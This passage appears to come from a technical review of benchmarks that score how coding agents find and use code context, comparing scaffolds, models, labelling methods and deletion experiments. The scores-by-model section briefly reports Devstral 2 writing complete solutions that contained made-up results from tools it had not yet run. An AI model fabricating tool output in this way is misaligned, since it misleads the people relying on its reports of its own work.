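Those four files could still affect precision, but only if they entered the final context. In mini-SWE-agent, the model decides whether they do. When it tries to submit its patch, the scaffold holds the submission back and asks it to list the code it examined to create the patch, leaving out tests and documentation. According to ContextBench's *Agent Trajectory Extractors*, a documentation page on how the software reads each scaffold's records, this list supplies the final context. ContextBench's *Evaluation Pipeline* instead defines the scored files as the ones the agent viewed. The extractor page is more specific and agrees with the paper, which describes the final context as reflecting the agent's own judgement of relevance.

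In the export run, a list of `export.py` and `pager.py` has a precision of 2/2, or 1.00. Everything the agent viewed has a precision of 3/9, or 0.33. The four extra files would lower that to 3/13, or 0.23, but the list's precision would stay at 1.00. If the gold context includes `test_export.py`, following the instruction to leave out tests also causes an evidence drop.

The request also differs between scaffolds. SWE-agent's request covers all the source files and line ranges the model examined, which is broader than the code it used for the patch. A model that followed both requests literally would list more code under SWE-agent after the same reading, and its precision would be lower as a result.

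### Scores by scaffold and by model

The team compared five scaffolds, all running GPT-5, on a smaller version of the benchmark. The scores in this table are for the final context.

| Scaffold | File recall | File precision | Line F1 | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 49.0% |
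| Agentless | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 45.2% |
| Prometheus | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 51.2% |

The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, had by far the highest file precision. The team call this a case of "The Bitter Lesson", the idea in AI research that simple general methods tend to outperform elaborate designs, and conclude that the other scaffolds may be over-engineered for finding context. Part of the gap between 0.71 and 0.54 could come from the different requests, though. Prometheus had the lowest precision but the highest resolve rate, so high precision didn't go with more solved tasks.

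Agentless has the highest line F1, but its score may not be comparable with the others. It equals, to three decimal places, the F1 calculated from that scaffold's average precision and recall. For the other four scaffolds, the published F1 is well below what this calculation gives.

The team also compared four models in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | AUC-Cov | Redundancy | Evidence drop | Resolve rate |
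|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 36.4% |

Line F1 was below 0.35 for every model, while file F1 was at least 0.60. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for search tools. The tool with the highest file recall (0.71 in its first 20 files) ranked only fourth by line F1 (0.017).

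The team write that models consistently favour recall over precision. The line scores support this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher precision than recall. Those two also had the highest evidence drops, with final lists that left out over 40% of the needed code they had viewed. They may have left out unneeded code at a similar or higher rate, which would raise their precision without any change in what they read, so their higher precision doesn't show that they read sparingly.

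In ContextBench's published scores, the resolve rate varies by 17 percentage points across the models and 6 across the scaffolds, which is consistent with the *Leaderboard* page's statement that the choice of model has a much larger effect than the scaffold. But file F1, which measures how well agents find context, varies more across the scaffolds (0.39 to 0.63) than across the models (0.60 to 0.63), although differences in how each scaffold records its context could account for much of the wider range.

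Such differences can affect redundancy too. On the same page, Prometheus has a redundancy of 0.422, SWE-agent 0.094 and Agentless 0.000. For SWE-agent, the software counts only views that specify a range of lines, so an agent could reopen a whole file several times without adding to its score. The figures of 0.49 to 0.71 for the four models are easier to compare because they all come from mini-SWE-agent. They indicate that, in a typical step, a model had already seen about half or more of what it viewed. Some of that repetition is useful, as when an agent looks at a function again after editing it.

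### Whether balanced reading helps

The models also divided their reading differently. GPT-5 took 5.9 steps of 119 lines each, while Devstral 2 took 22.2 steps of 12 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in between, with 14.4 steps of 30 lines, and resolved the most tasks. The ContextBench team infers that a balanced strategy gives better results, and the project's website lists as a key finding that balanced retrieval brings higher accuracy at lower cost.

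Four models are too few to support that conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also in between, with 7.6 steps of 26 lines, but it resolved the fewest tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $0.76 per task, more than GPT-5 at $0.45 or Gemini 2.5 Pro at $0.38. The models also differ in general coding ability and in price per token, and either difference could produce the same pattern. A proper test would keep the model fixed and vary how much it reads at each step.

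One of the four sets of trajectories, from Devstral 2, is also questionable. The model often wrote a complete solution in one message, including made-up results from tools it hadn't yet run. In one case, the scaffold, which allowed one action per message, rejected a message containing 107, and the model then submitted its work. The team suspects that Devstral 2 had seen benchmark tasks in training, or that its training did not suit the way mini-SWE-agent works.

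The four models rank in the same order by file recall as by resolve rate, but this is weak evidence of a link between recall and success. Two unrelated rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical, and the benchmark has many scores to compare with the resolve rate, so one could match by chance. Ranking by line recall instead reverses the top two models.

In mini-SWE-agent, the model writes its list after it has finished the patch, so leaving a function off the list cannot have made the patch fail. This weakens the team's suggestion that high evidence drop probably explains the low resolve rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2. A model that misunderstood the bug might both write a bad patch and list the wrong code, while another might use a function correctly and not list it.

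### Scoring what newer agents view

Li and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by giving separate scores to the code an agent viewed and the code it cited. In September 2026 they published results for seven models in mini-SWE-agent, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents saw the commit and the repository but no description of any vulnerability. They explored the repository, gave a verdict, and listed the code that supported it.

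At the level of functions and similar blocks, the models viewed 73–92% of the gold context, but about 79–91% of what they viewed was outside it (precision of 0.087 to 0.208).

The lists they submitted were far more selective. GPT-5.5 viewed 73% of the gold context and cited 36%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next viewed 86% and cited 13%. Applying the formula for evidence drop to these averages gives about 0.50 and 0.85, compared with 0.18 to 0.44 for the four models in *ContextBench*. A final list is therefore a poor record of what these agents read. The task may explain some of the larger drop, because a reviewer who has enough evidence for a verdict has little reason to cite the rest.

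The low precision of the viewed code is better evidence of surplus reading than any score based on a final list, but the labels still reflect hindsight. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 drafted them for the annotator using the vulnerability's description and its fix. An agent without this information may have to follow several suspicious paths and establish that most of them are safe. The gold context contains only the evidence for the known vulnerability, so reading that rules out other problems lowers the agent's precision. Li and colleagues regard the low precision as expected because an agent can't know in advance which of the files it opens will matter.

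## Context that successful runs and project records mark as needed

Marking needed code by hand is slow, and experts may disagree about whether a helper function or a configuration file belongs in the context. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its labels from successful agent runs. If several agents read the same lines before producing a working patch, the benchmark generally treats those lines as needed. These labels can include code that the patch doesn't change, such as `pager.py`, but they can also include anything that all the agents read without needing it.

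### From successful runs to labels

The benchmark dates from June 2026 and has 848 tasks from 203 repositories in ten programming languages. Zhang and colleagues took the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and kept only those with at least two successful runs by strong models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks average 2.9 runs each.

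A program extracts every read it can match to a file and a range of lines. These reads include views in an editor tool, commands that print part of a file, and lines that a search returned. If an agent opened a whole file, every line counts as read.

The program then keeps the lines that appear in all the successful runs. In Zhang and colleagues' example, one agent read lines 40–80 of `parser.py` and another read lines 60–100. The 21 lines that both agents read (60–80) become core context, and the 40 lines that only one read become optional context.

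An intersection of agents' reads can leave out needed information when agents find it in different files. For example, one agent might learn the expected format of the export file from `test_export.py` and another from the older exporter. Both needed the format, but neither file is in the intersection. The researchers therefore use a language model to review optional reads that agents visited repeatedly, or that are next to core context or close to the changed code. The model promotes the reads it classifies as essential to the issue, with a reason and an exact range of lines for each. The researchers then check the results by hand and remove any they can't support.

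SWE-Explore's finished core context averages 4.3 files and 1,578 lines, while the patches change an average of 1.4 files. ContextBench's experts marked almost as many files (4.0) but only 460 lines. The benchmarks use different tasks, but much of the gap probably comes from how SWE-Explore records reads, since opening a whole file can add hundreds of lines that an expert would leave out.

Reading styles also change from one model to the next. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classified the actions in 143,209 runs. In the same generic scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 used a command that prints a chosen range of lines for 6.9% of its reads, while Claude Opus 5 used it for 57.7%. Opus 4.6 may have read parts of files in other ways. If core context is the intersection of what different runs read, it can be no wider than the narrowest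 read, so replacing an older model with a newer one could shrink a task's core context even when the task's requirements stay the same.

### Habits that successful agents share

Suppose agents open the README in 90% of runs, whether or not it helps. The chance that three independent runs all open it is 0.9³, or 73%. A detour that agents make in only 20% of runs has a 0.8% chance of appearing in all three. Keeping only the steps that all the runs share therefore usually removes one agent's detours but often leaves in a common habit.

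If the README does get into the core context for the export bug, the files marked as needed are `export.py`, `pager.py`, `test_export.py` and the README. An agent that reads all four has a precision and recall of 4/4, so its score doesn't show that it read a file it didn't need. An agent that skips only the README has a recall of 3/4, so it loses points for leaving out a file the task didn't require.

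The hand check could catch this, but Zhang and colleagues describe its scope in two different ways. According to their main text, they audited the labels for every task, while their appendix mentions only the regions that the language model promoted. If the appendix is right, nobody checks a README that every agent opened, because it is already in the intersection and needs no promotion. The check does test for relevance, not just how often agents opened a region. However, a region passes if a successful solution plausibly relied on it, which is a weaker condition than that no solution could succeed without it.

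Another option is to filter reads by what the agent did with them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CodeGrep* to get labels for training a search model from 67,074 OpenHands runs. They discarded documentation files, then had a language model judge each remaining file from what the agent wrote immediately after opening it. They also dropped files that the agent wrote very little about, and added the files in the reference patch. Only 47.7% of the runs produced a usable training example. They attribute most of the loss to misdirected reads and documentation lookups.

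This method removes the README by rule, even in the rare task that depends on it. It would be less effective at removing a configuration file that an agent always opens and comments on. The judging was also lenient, because any answer other than a clear "not relevant" counted as relevant.

SWE-Explore has another source of circularity, because GPT-5.4 produced some of the successful runs behind the labels and is also the model for all the agents in the benchmark's main comparison. When Zhang and colleagues tried six models in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini found about 65% of the core files and the other four found 34–54%. The GPT models may search better, but they may also explore code in a similar way to the runs behind the labels. Gemini 3 Pro also produced some of those runs but found only 37%, so contributing runs is not enough for a high score.

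### Scoring a list of five regions

SWE-Explore scores each search tool or agent, which it calls an explorer, on up to five ranges of lines that it returns, with the most relevant first, rather than on everything it reads. Suppose an explorer returns a single range, lines 40–100 of `parser.py`, and these are all the lines that either of the two successful agents read in that file.

| Score | Meaning | Result |
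|---|---|---|
| Line precision | Share of the returned lines that are core context | 21/61 = 0.34 |
| Line recall | Share of the core lines that the explorer returned | 21/21 = 1.00 |
| Context efficiency | Share of the returned lines that are core or optional context | 61/61 = 1.00 |

Context efficiency gives full credit for the 40 optional lines. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reads outside the intersection include exploratory detours and redundant file openings, so an explorer could return nothing but one successful agent's detours and still score 1.00. Neither precision nor context efficiency detects unneeded context that all the successful runs read, and context efficiency also misses unneeded context that only one of them read.

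Two more scores depend on the order of the list. First useful hit is 1 − i/n, where n is the number of ranges returned and i is the number that come before the first one with any core context. If the third of five ranges is the first useful one, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Recall under a line budget counts only the ranges at the top of the list that fit within a fixed number of lines. With a budget of 50 lines, the 61-line range from `parser.py` does not fit, so recall falls from 1 to 0.

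### The right files, but few of the lines

The table shows scores for 14 explorers. The last column comes from a separate repair test on 150 tasks, in which GPT-5.4 had to write a patch while seeing only the ranges the explorer returned. "Oracle" returns the core context, within the five-range limit. The next nine rows are agents, all running GPT-5.4. TF-IDF and BM25 are keyword searches, and Potion compares texts by their meaning.

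| Explorer | Core files found | Line recall | Context efficiency | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 59.3% |
| Codex | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 50.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 48.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 47.7% |
| OrcaLoca | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 45.3% |
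| AutoCodeRover | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 44.7% |
| LocAgent | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 44.7% |
| AweAgent | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 41.3% |
| TF-IDF | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 26.0% |
| Potion | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 23.3% |
| BM25 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 12.7% |
| Random code | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.7% |

The five general-purpose coding agents (Codex, mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, OpenHands and AweAgent) found 64–68% of the core files but returned only 14–19% of the core lines. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these agents do not explore broadly enough.

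Low line recall is weak evidence that agents read too little of the needed context, because an agent may have read far more than it put in its five ranges. The labels also contain whole files, while agents tend to return single functions. Even the oracle reaches a recall of only 0.58 with a 500-line budget, since the average core context is three times that long. CoSIL, a system built to find code, reached 0.79 partly by returning whole files.

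Some lines also seem to have been labelled by accident. In a task from the Python library scikit-learn, the core context has 26 lines, and 21 of them are lines 850–870 of `supervised.py`. The function that needed fixing ends at line 859. Claude Code returned the whole function and the labelled lines of the test file, but its line recall was only 15/26, or 0.58, because it missed the 11 lines after the function. Those lines probably became core context because the successful agents all viewed code past the end of the function.

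As the oracle, GPT-5.4 resolved only 59.7% of the tasks from the core context, even though strong agents had already solved every task at least twice. Some of the failures may be due to chance, and the limit of five ranges removed a little of the context, but the labels still do not reliably give a model enough context to solve a task.

### Whether context efficiency predicts repair

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between an explorer's context efficiency and the resolve rate in the repair test. If agents that return less irrelevant code do fix more bugs, the score would be useful even though its labels are lenient.

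The correlation is high mostly because the explorers vary so widely. Random code and the three simple search tools score lowest in both columns, and the oracle scores highest. Almost any sensible score would separate those groups and so correlate strongly with repair. A more useful score would also distinguish between competent agents.

The reported correlation of 0.95 uses the average resolve rate of two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the paper gives each explorer's rate only for GPT-5.4. Recalculated with those rates, the correlation is 0.91 across all 14 rows. Across the nine agents alone, it is 0.32, or 0.06 without CoSIL. With only nine points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

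Line recall seems to do better, with a correlation of 0.82 across the nine agents, but this also depends on CoSIL. Without CoSIL, the correlation is 0.14. CoSIL resolved nearly as many tasks as the oracle, even though 47% of the ranges it returned did not overlap with anything the successful agents had read. Most of those ranges were probably short files, because its context efficiency by lines was still 0.90.

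OrcaLoca has the lowest context efficiency of the nine agents but a higher resolve rate than three of them. Almost none of the ranges it returned were irrelevant, so its low efficiency suggests that it often returned an empty list, which scores zero. The repair test used only 150 tasks, and OrcaLoca may have returned more on those than on the full benchmark.

Changing one setting of a single search tool gives a cleaner test than comparing unrelated systems. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a patch for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks using 12 code snippets and no tools. The snippets all came from different files under one setting, while the other allowed several from the same file.

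| Setting | Prompts with a changed file | Share of the changed lines shown | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet per file | 87.8% | 9.0% | 39.2% |
| Several snippets per file allowed | 80.6% | 17.9% | 46.8% |

The setting with better file recall resolved fewer issues, perhaps because it showed the model less of the code that had to change. With BM25 as the search tool, however, one snippet per file was better by 3.2 percentage points.

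Adkins and Trapaidze also gave the same snippets to Claude Sonnet 5 in a scaffold that let it open any file. It resolved 65.9% of the issues with one snippet per file and 64.5% without that limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent that can keep reading can make up for a poor starting list. SWE-Explore's repair test does not allow further reading, so even a strong correlation there would be weak evidence about agents in ordinary use.

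### Labels from the project's own records

Agents' reading habits can't have influenced project records made before anyone ran an agent on the project. *Agent Retrieval Bench*, from July 2026, takes its labels from pull requests, review comments and test failures in 25 repositories. It has 345 samples with labelled files and another 82 that test whether a search tool can detect that the repository contains nothing useful.

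| What the agent receives | Files that count as needed | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| A pull request's description and a summary of the code it changes | Existing tests changed in the same pull request | 106 |
| A review comment and the file it refers to | Other files the developer changed in response | 80 |
| The command and output of a failing test | Source files changed to fix the cause | 101 |
| One edit and its purpose | Other files changed along with it | 58 |

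In one sample from the Go web framework Gin, a test doesn't compile because the name `runtimeVersion` is undefined. The only file in the error message is `debug_test.go`, but the labelled file is `debug.go`, where the developers fixed the problem. `debug_test.go` isn't labelled because the agent already knows about it.

All four kinds of label depend on files that someone changed. The benchmark therefore avoids the shared habits in SWE-Explore's labels, but like the reference patch, it leaves out files such as `pager.py`, which an agent has to understand but not edit. The labeled files are also much longer than the evidence in them. Where line labels exist, the relevant part has a median length of 27 lines, or 4.7% of the file.

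### Samples on which agents never reached a labelled file

The benchmark includes logs from three agents on 287 samples, which cover every kind in the table except the last. GPT-5.4-mini read 3.2 files per sample and reached no labelled file in 35.2% of samples. Codex read about twice as many files and reached no labelled file in 27.2% of samples with GPT-5.4 and 29.3% with GPT-5.5. When the agents reached a labelled file, it was usually by their second or third step.

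The agents didn't write patches, and nobody tested whether they could have done so without the labelled files, so these rates don't show how often the agents would have failed. The misses also varied widely with the type of task. In a separate test where Codex could only list folders, search and read, it reached a labelled file in 91% of the test failures, 42% of the pull requests and 26% of the review comments.

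One explanation is that review comments often barely indicate which other files matter. In a sample from Tokio, a Rust library, the reviewer asks only for a test of one more case. The labelled file is `chan.rs`, which implements the feature under test, because the developer later changed it. An agent could reasonably add the requested test without opening `chan.rs`, and the benchmark would record a miss.

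### Context that fits a budget

*Agent Retrieval Bench* also measures how much of the labelled context a search tool would get into a prompt of limited size. Budgeted context yield fills the prompt with files in the order the tool ranks them, and cuts off the last one where the budget B runs out. For N samples, where Gᵢ is the set of labelled files for sample i,

BCY@B = (1/N) × Σ (labelled files in the prompt for sample i) / |Gᵢ|

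A file counts as in the prompt if at least one token of its content fits. Suppose `export.py` and `pager.py` are the labelled files, the budget is 8,000 tokens, and a tool ranks four files in this order:

| File | Length in tokens | Tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| `export.py` | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| README | 500 | 500 |
| `pager.py` | 2,000 | 500 |

Both labelled files are at least partly in the prompt, so the yield is 2/2, or 1.00, although three quarters of `pager.py` is missing. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, the changelog would fill the prompt and the yield would fall to 0. A file counts if even one of its tokens is in the prompt, but raising the minimum to 128 tokens lowered no tool's score by more than 0.01.

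The changelog lowers the yield in the smaller prompt because it takes up space before a labelled file. Without it, part of `export.py` would fit and the yield would be 0.50. Any number of irrelevant files can follow the labelled ones without changing the yield. The measure therefore detects surplus context only when it pushes labelled content out of the prompt.

The share of the prompt that comes from unlabelled files would measure surplus more directly. *Agent Retrieval Bench* uses it only as a diagnostic, because a useful file that nobody labelled would count as waste. The 287 samples average 1.4 labelled files each, while Codex with GPT-5.4 viewed files about 6.2 times per sample. Even if it had found every labelled file and opened each one once, about three quarters of its views would have counted as waste.

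## Deleting material and rerunning the task

The labels described so far depend mostly on what developers changed, experts marked or other agents read. An ablation is more direct because it removes part of the context and tests whether a model can still solve the task.

### Sufficient and 1-minimal contexts

In *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026) look for minimal sufficient contexts for models that already have the issue text and the location of the fault. They call these contexts 1-minimal, because removing any single element breaks the fix. A 1-minimal context is not necessarily the smallest sufficient one. Finding the smallest might require testing every subset, and a context of 50 segments has about 10¹⁵ subsets.

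A 1-minimal context can still contain material the task doesn't require. Suppose two functions make sense together, but either one alone misleads the model. Removing either one alone breaks the fix, so both stay, even if removing both would do no harm.

Partial context can mislead a model. Jia and colleagues describe a Django issue that a model resolved with all the retrieved context and with none of it. The model failed when two compression tools discarded most of the context but kept one function. A condition in that function led the model to add a restriction that broke the tests.

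### Delta debugging on eight segments

Delta debugging is a standard way to find a 1-minimal set. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), it was first used on bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often contained long web pages where only a small part caused the crash. The aim then was to shrink the page while preserving the crash, whereas here it is to shrink the context while preserving a passing patch.

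*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* sets out the algorithm, which starts by dividing the material into two halves:

1. Test each part alone. If one suffices, keep only that part and start again with its two halves.
2. Otherwise, test the context without each part in turn. If it still suffices without one, drop that part and return to step 1.
3. If neither step works, divide the parts further and repeat. Stop when every part is a single segment and no deletion works.

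Suppose a context has eight segments and the fix needs only segments 3 and 6. The table leaves out tests whose results the algorithm already has.

| Segments the model sees | Result | Segments remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | Both fail | 1–8 |
| 1–2, then 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 | All fail | 1–8 |
| 3–8 | Passes | 3–8 |
| 3, 4, 7 and 8 | Fails | 3–8 |
| 3–6 | Passes | 3–6 |
| 3, then 4, 5 and 6, each alone | All fail | 3–6 |
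| 4–6 | Fails | 3–6 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | Passes | 3, 5 and 6 |
| 3 and 6 | Passes | 3 and 6 |

The search took 16 tests, out of 256 possible subsets. Deleting the segments one at a time, and keeping every deletion that worked, would have taken only eight. Delta debugging saves effort when a long context has few needed segments, because one test can then discard dozens of the others. *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022) gives its worst case as n² + 3n tests, which is 2,650 for 50 segments.

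### A search for minimal contexts

In March 2026, Jia and colleagues reported a large-scale search of this kind. They drew 10,000 issues at random from SWE-smith, a dataset of about 50,000 issues from 128 repositories. Agentless retrieved the initial context for each issue, and Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the patches. A program split the code into files, functions and blocks of statements. Wherever it removed code, it inserted a note giving the number of missing lines.

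Delta debugging has to start from a context that works, but the retrieved context often failed, so the first stage is a genetic search that looks for one. Each candidate context is a list of ones and zeros marking which files and functions are included. The program keeps the best fifth of the candidates, creates new ones by swapping whole files between pairs, and adds or removes a few units at random. Candidates that fail the tests score higher if they include files that the reference patch changes, code that the failing tests run, or names that appear in the patch. The search stops at the first candidate that passes.

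In the second stage, hierarchical delta debugging, the program tries to delete whole files, then functions within the remaining files, then blocks within the remaining functions. For each test in either stage, the model writes several patches, and the context counts as sufficient if at least half of them pass.

The search found a sufficient context for only 3,157 of the 10,000 issues. For these issues, it cut the average context from 49.6 segments to 4.15, leaving 8.4% of the segments.

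The number of segments kept is more informative than the percentage, which depends heavily on how much code Agentless retrieved. The search kept more than 11% of segments in contexts of up to 20 segments and less than 2% in contexts of over 200, but 2% of 200 is still four segments. The kind of code also mattered. The search kept 39.2% of data classes and type definitions but only 7.2% of general utility functions.

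The count of about four segments probably understates how much an agent has to read. The model already had the location of the fault, so the count leaves out any reading needed to find it. The average also excludes the 6,843 issues for which the search found no sufficient context. Those issues are probably harder on the whole and may require more code.

Without the genetic search, the number of issues for which the team could minimize the context fell by 52.7%. This suggests that in roughly 1,700 cases, the full context failed but part of it worked. Surplus code may have distracted the model, but luck could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model fixes an issue 20% of the time regardless of context, and a context seems sufficient if at least two of four patches pass. Each context then has an 18% chance of seeming sufficient, so a search that tries 20 contexts has a 98% chance of finding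 at least one that does.

### When either of two pieces will do

Suppose the export fix needs `export.py`, `pager.py` and either `test_export.py` or the older exporter. Deleting `test_export.py` and the older exporter one at a time makes both look unnecessary, as happens with any two pieces that can substitute for each other.

Delta debugging avoids this mistake because it doesn't restore what it has deleted. Once it deletes `test_export.py`, the older exporter becomes necessary and stays. Deleting the older exporter first would keep `test_export.py` instead, so the result depends on the order of deletion, though both results are 1-minimal.

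This matters when researchers score an agent against a minimal context. Suppose the search happened to keep the older exporter, and an agent read `export.py`, `pager.py` and `test_export.py`. The agent needed every file it read, yet its precision and recall are both 2/3.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a task can have several sufficient contexts, and give the same example of two alternative helper functions. Their program tries to delete low-priority code first. Because the priorities come partly from the reference patch, the surviving context will tend to be the one closest to the developers' solution.

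A minimal context can support a different fix from the one the developers wrote. For one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, the developers' patch reads a stored value called `_original_dpi`. The minimal context omits that value but includes a line that shows how the program scales the resolution. Given a compressed context that included this line, a model calculated the correct value instead of looking it up.

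### The model and the pass mark

A more capable model might infer how `pager.py` numbers its pages from the way `export.py` calls it, while a weaker one has to read the function. The minimal context for the first model would then leave out `pager.py`. Jia and colleagues accept that minimal contexts may vary across models, but point out that contexts found with Qwen3-Coder-30B helped them train a compression tool that worked for three other models. This suggests that the models' needs overlap, but the tool kept about a sixth of the original tokens, so the models may still need different parts of what it kept.

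Whether a file counts as required also depends on the pass mark. Suppose a model fixes the export bug 60% of the time with `test_export.py` in view and 45% of the time without it. If at least half of a large number of patches must pass, the fix requires the file. If one success in five attempts is enough, as in ContextBench, the model passes 95% of the time without the file, so the file appears unnecessary. If 90% of patches must pass, neither context is sufficient.

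An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the open model DeepSWE-preview ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They estimated from these runs that, in one scaffold, the model would resolve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

### Taking away the retrieved code

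Jia and colleagues also ran a simpler ablation on SWE-bench Verified. Three models wrote patches with all the context Agentless had retrieved, with only the issue and the suspected fault location, or with compressed context. A small model trained on the minimal contexts compressed the context without access to the reference patch or the tests.

| Model | Average retrieved context | Resolved with retrieved context | Resolved with issue and location only | Resolved with compressed context |
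|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15,690 tokens | 266 | 262 | 289 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15,921 tokens | 239 | 231 | 261 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7,761 tokens | 200 | 193 | 210 |

Removing all the retrieved context lowered the number of resolved tasks by only four to eight out of 500. The prompts without it still averaged 2,255 tokens for GPT-5.2, so they probably included the suspect code as well as its location.

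Despite these small differences, the retrieved code may have supplied an essential definition in some tasks and misled the model in others, so that the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The results for compressed context support this explanation, since all three models did better with a selection of the code than with all or none of it. Jia and colleagues conclude that context helps only when it is well chosen.

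Training on minimal contexts may not be the main reason for GPT-5.2's gain. LongCodeZip, a compression tool that ranks code by statistical relevance to the task, raised GPT-5.2's total to 284, close to the 289 it reached with the team's own tool. But LongCodeZip left the totals for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-Next almost unchanged, at 238 and 199.

### Whole files, skeletons or only the code to edit

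Sam-Bodden's experiment with oracle localization also had an intermediate version, which showed the surroundings of the code to edit in outline. SWE-bench Verified has 71 tasks whose patches change at least two files, and the experiment used 70 of them because one reference patch failed its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the files in one of three forms:

| What the model saw | Average context | Tasks resolved | Context tokens per resolved task |
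|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 25,426 tokens | 19 | 93,700 |
| Code to edit, with the rest as skeletons | 8,629 tokens | 23 | 26,300 |
| Code to edit, with the rest deleted | 6,876 tokens | 25 | 19,300 |

A skeleton gives the outlines of classes and functions without the code inside them. Skeletons did not work better than deletion, though Sam-Bodden had predicted before collecting any data that they would. Six tasks succeeded only with deletion and four only with skeletons, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

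The gap between whole files and deletion is larger but harder to interpret, because only the shorter forms show where to edit. Seven tasks succeeded only with deletion and one succeeded only with whole files (p = 0.07). Comparing skeletons with deletion is fairer because both give the same hint.

The model also had only one attempt at each task, except that it could retry up to twice if its edits didn't match the text of the files. It couldn't run tests or open other files. A real agent could look up a missing definition, so its results might depend less on the form of the initial context.

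None of the three forms included files that the developers left unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show whether a file like `pager.py` matters. The surroundings added no measurable benefit, but the model still failed on 45 of the 70 tasks with them deleted, so the result doesn't show that the remaining code was sufficient.

Sam-Bodden also tested whether a summary could replace the code. Sonnet 4.6 answered 45 questions, taken from the projects' tests, about how 15 classes behave. It got 27 right from the source code but only four from summaries of about 170 tokens. The score was the same whether Sonnet 4.6 or a much smaller model wrote the summaries.

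### Missing code and added noise

Zhang and colleagues directly compared the effects of missing and extra code. They showed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the regions in SWE-Explore's core context and hid the rest of the repository. In a second version, they replaced the missing regions with random code from outside the core context to keep the total amount of code the same. They used two sets of 150 tasks, one easier than the other.

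On the easier tasks, the resolve rate stayed low until half of the core regions were visible, then jumped as that share rose from 50% to 75%. Once the models had 75%, the random code made little difference. It hurt most when they had no core context, lowering the resolve rate by 7–9 percentage points. On the harder tasks, neither the core regions nor the random code had much effect, probably because the models would have failed anyway.

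Zhang and colleagues conclude that missing code does more harm than surplus code. The jump supports this conclusion because it suggests that a fix often depends on several pieces of code at once. It also suggests that the core context contains some surplus, since removing a quarter of the core regions should have kept the resolve rate low if each fix needed all of them. The evidence is indirect, though, because tasks with only one or two core regions can't lose exactly a quarter of them.

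The experiment is less informative about excess gathering. Random code only filled gaps left by missing core code, so when 100% of the core code was present, there was no random code and the two versions were identical. An agent that gathers too much usually has the needed code plus a lot of other material, a combination Zhang and colleagues didn't test. The extra material an agent gathers also usually resembles the code it is looking for, unlike the random code in the experiment. The older exporter, for example, could mislead a model more easily than an unrelated file could.

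In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models 64,000-token prompts for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each prompt contained every file in the reference patch and a large surplus of other material. Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 7% of the tasks. GPT-5-nano resolved none, although it had resolved 31% when run as an agent in mini-SWE-agent.

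The surplus may not be the main cause of these failures. The experiment had no version with the same files and less surplus, and many patches failed because of wrong line numbers or malformed headers. Sam-Bodden found in development tests that seven of nine patches written in this format could not be applied, and so had a program build the patches instead. Both models are also small, and stronger ones may do better.

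### What the model already remembers

If a model remembers a file from its training data, deleting the file from the context may not change the result. The file would then seem unnecessary for the task, when the model just didn't need to read it again.

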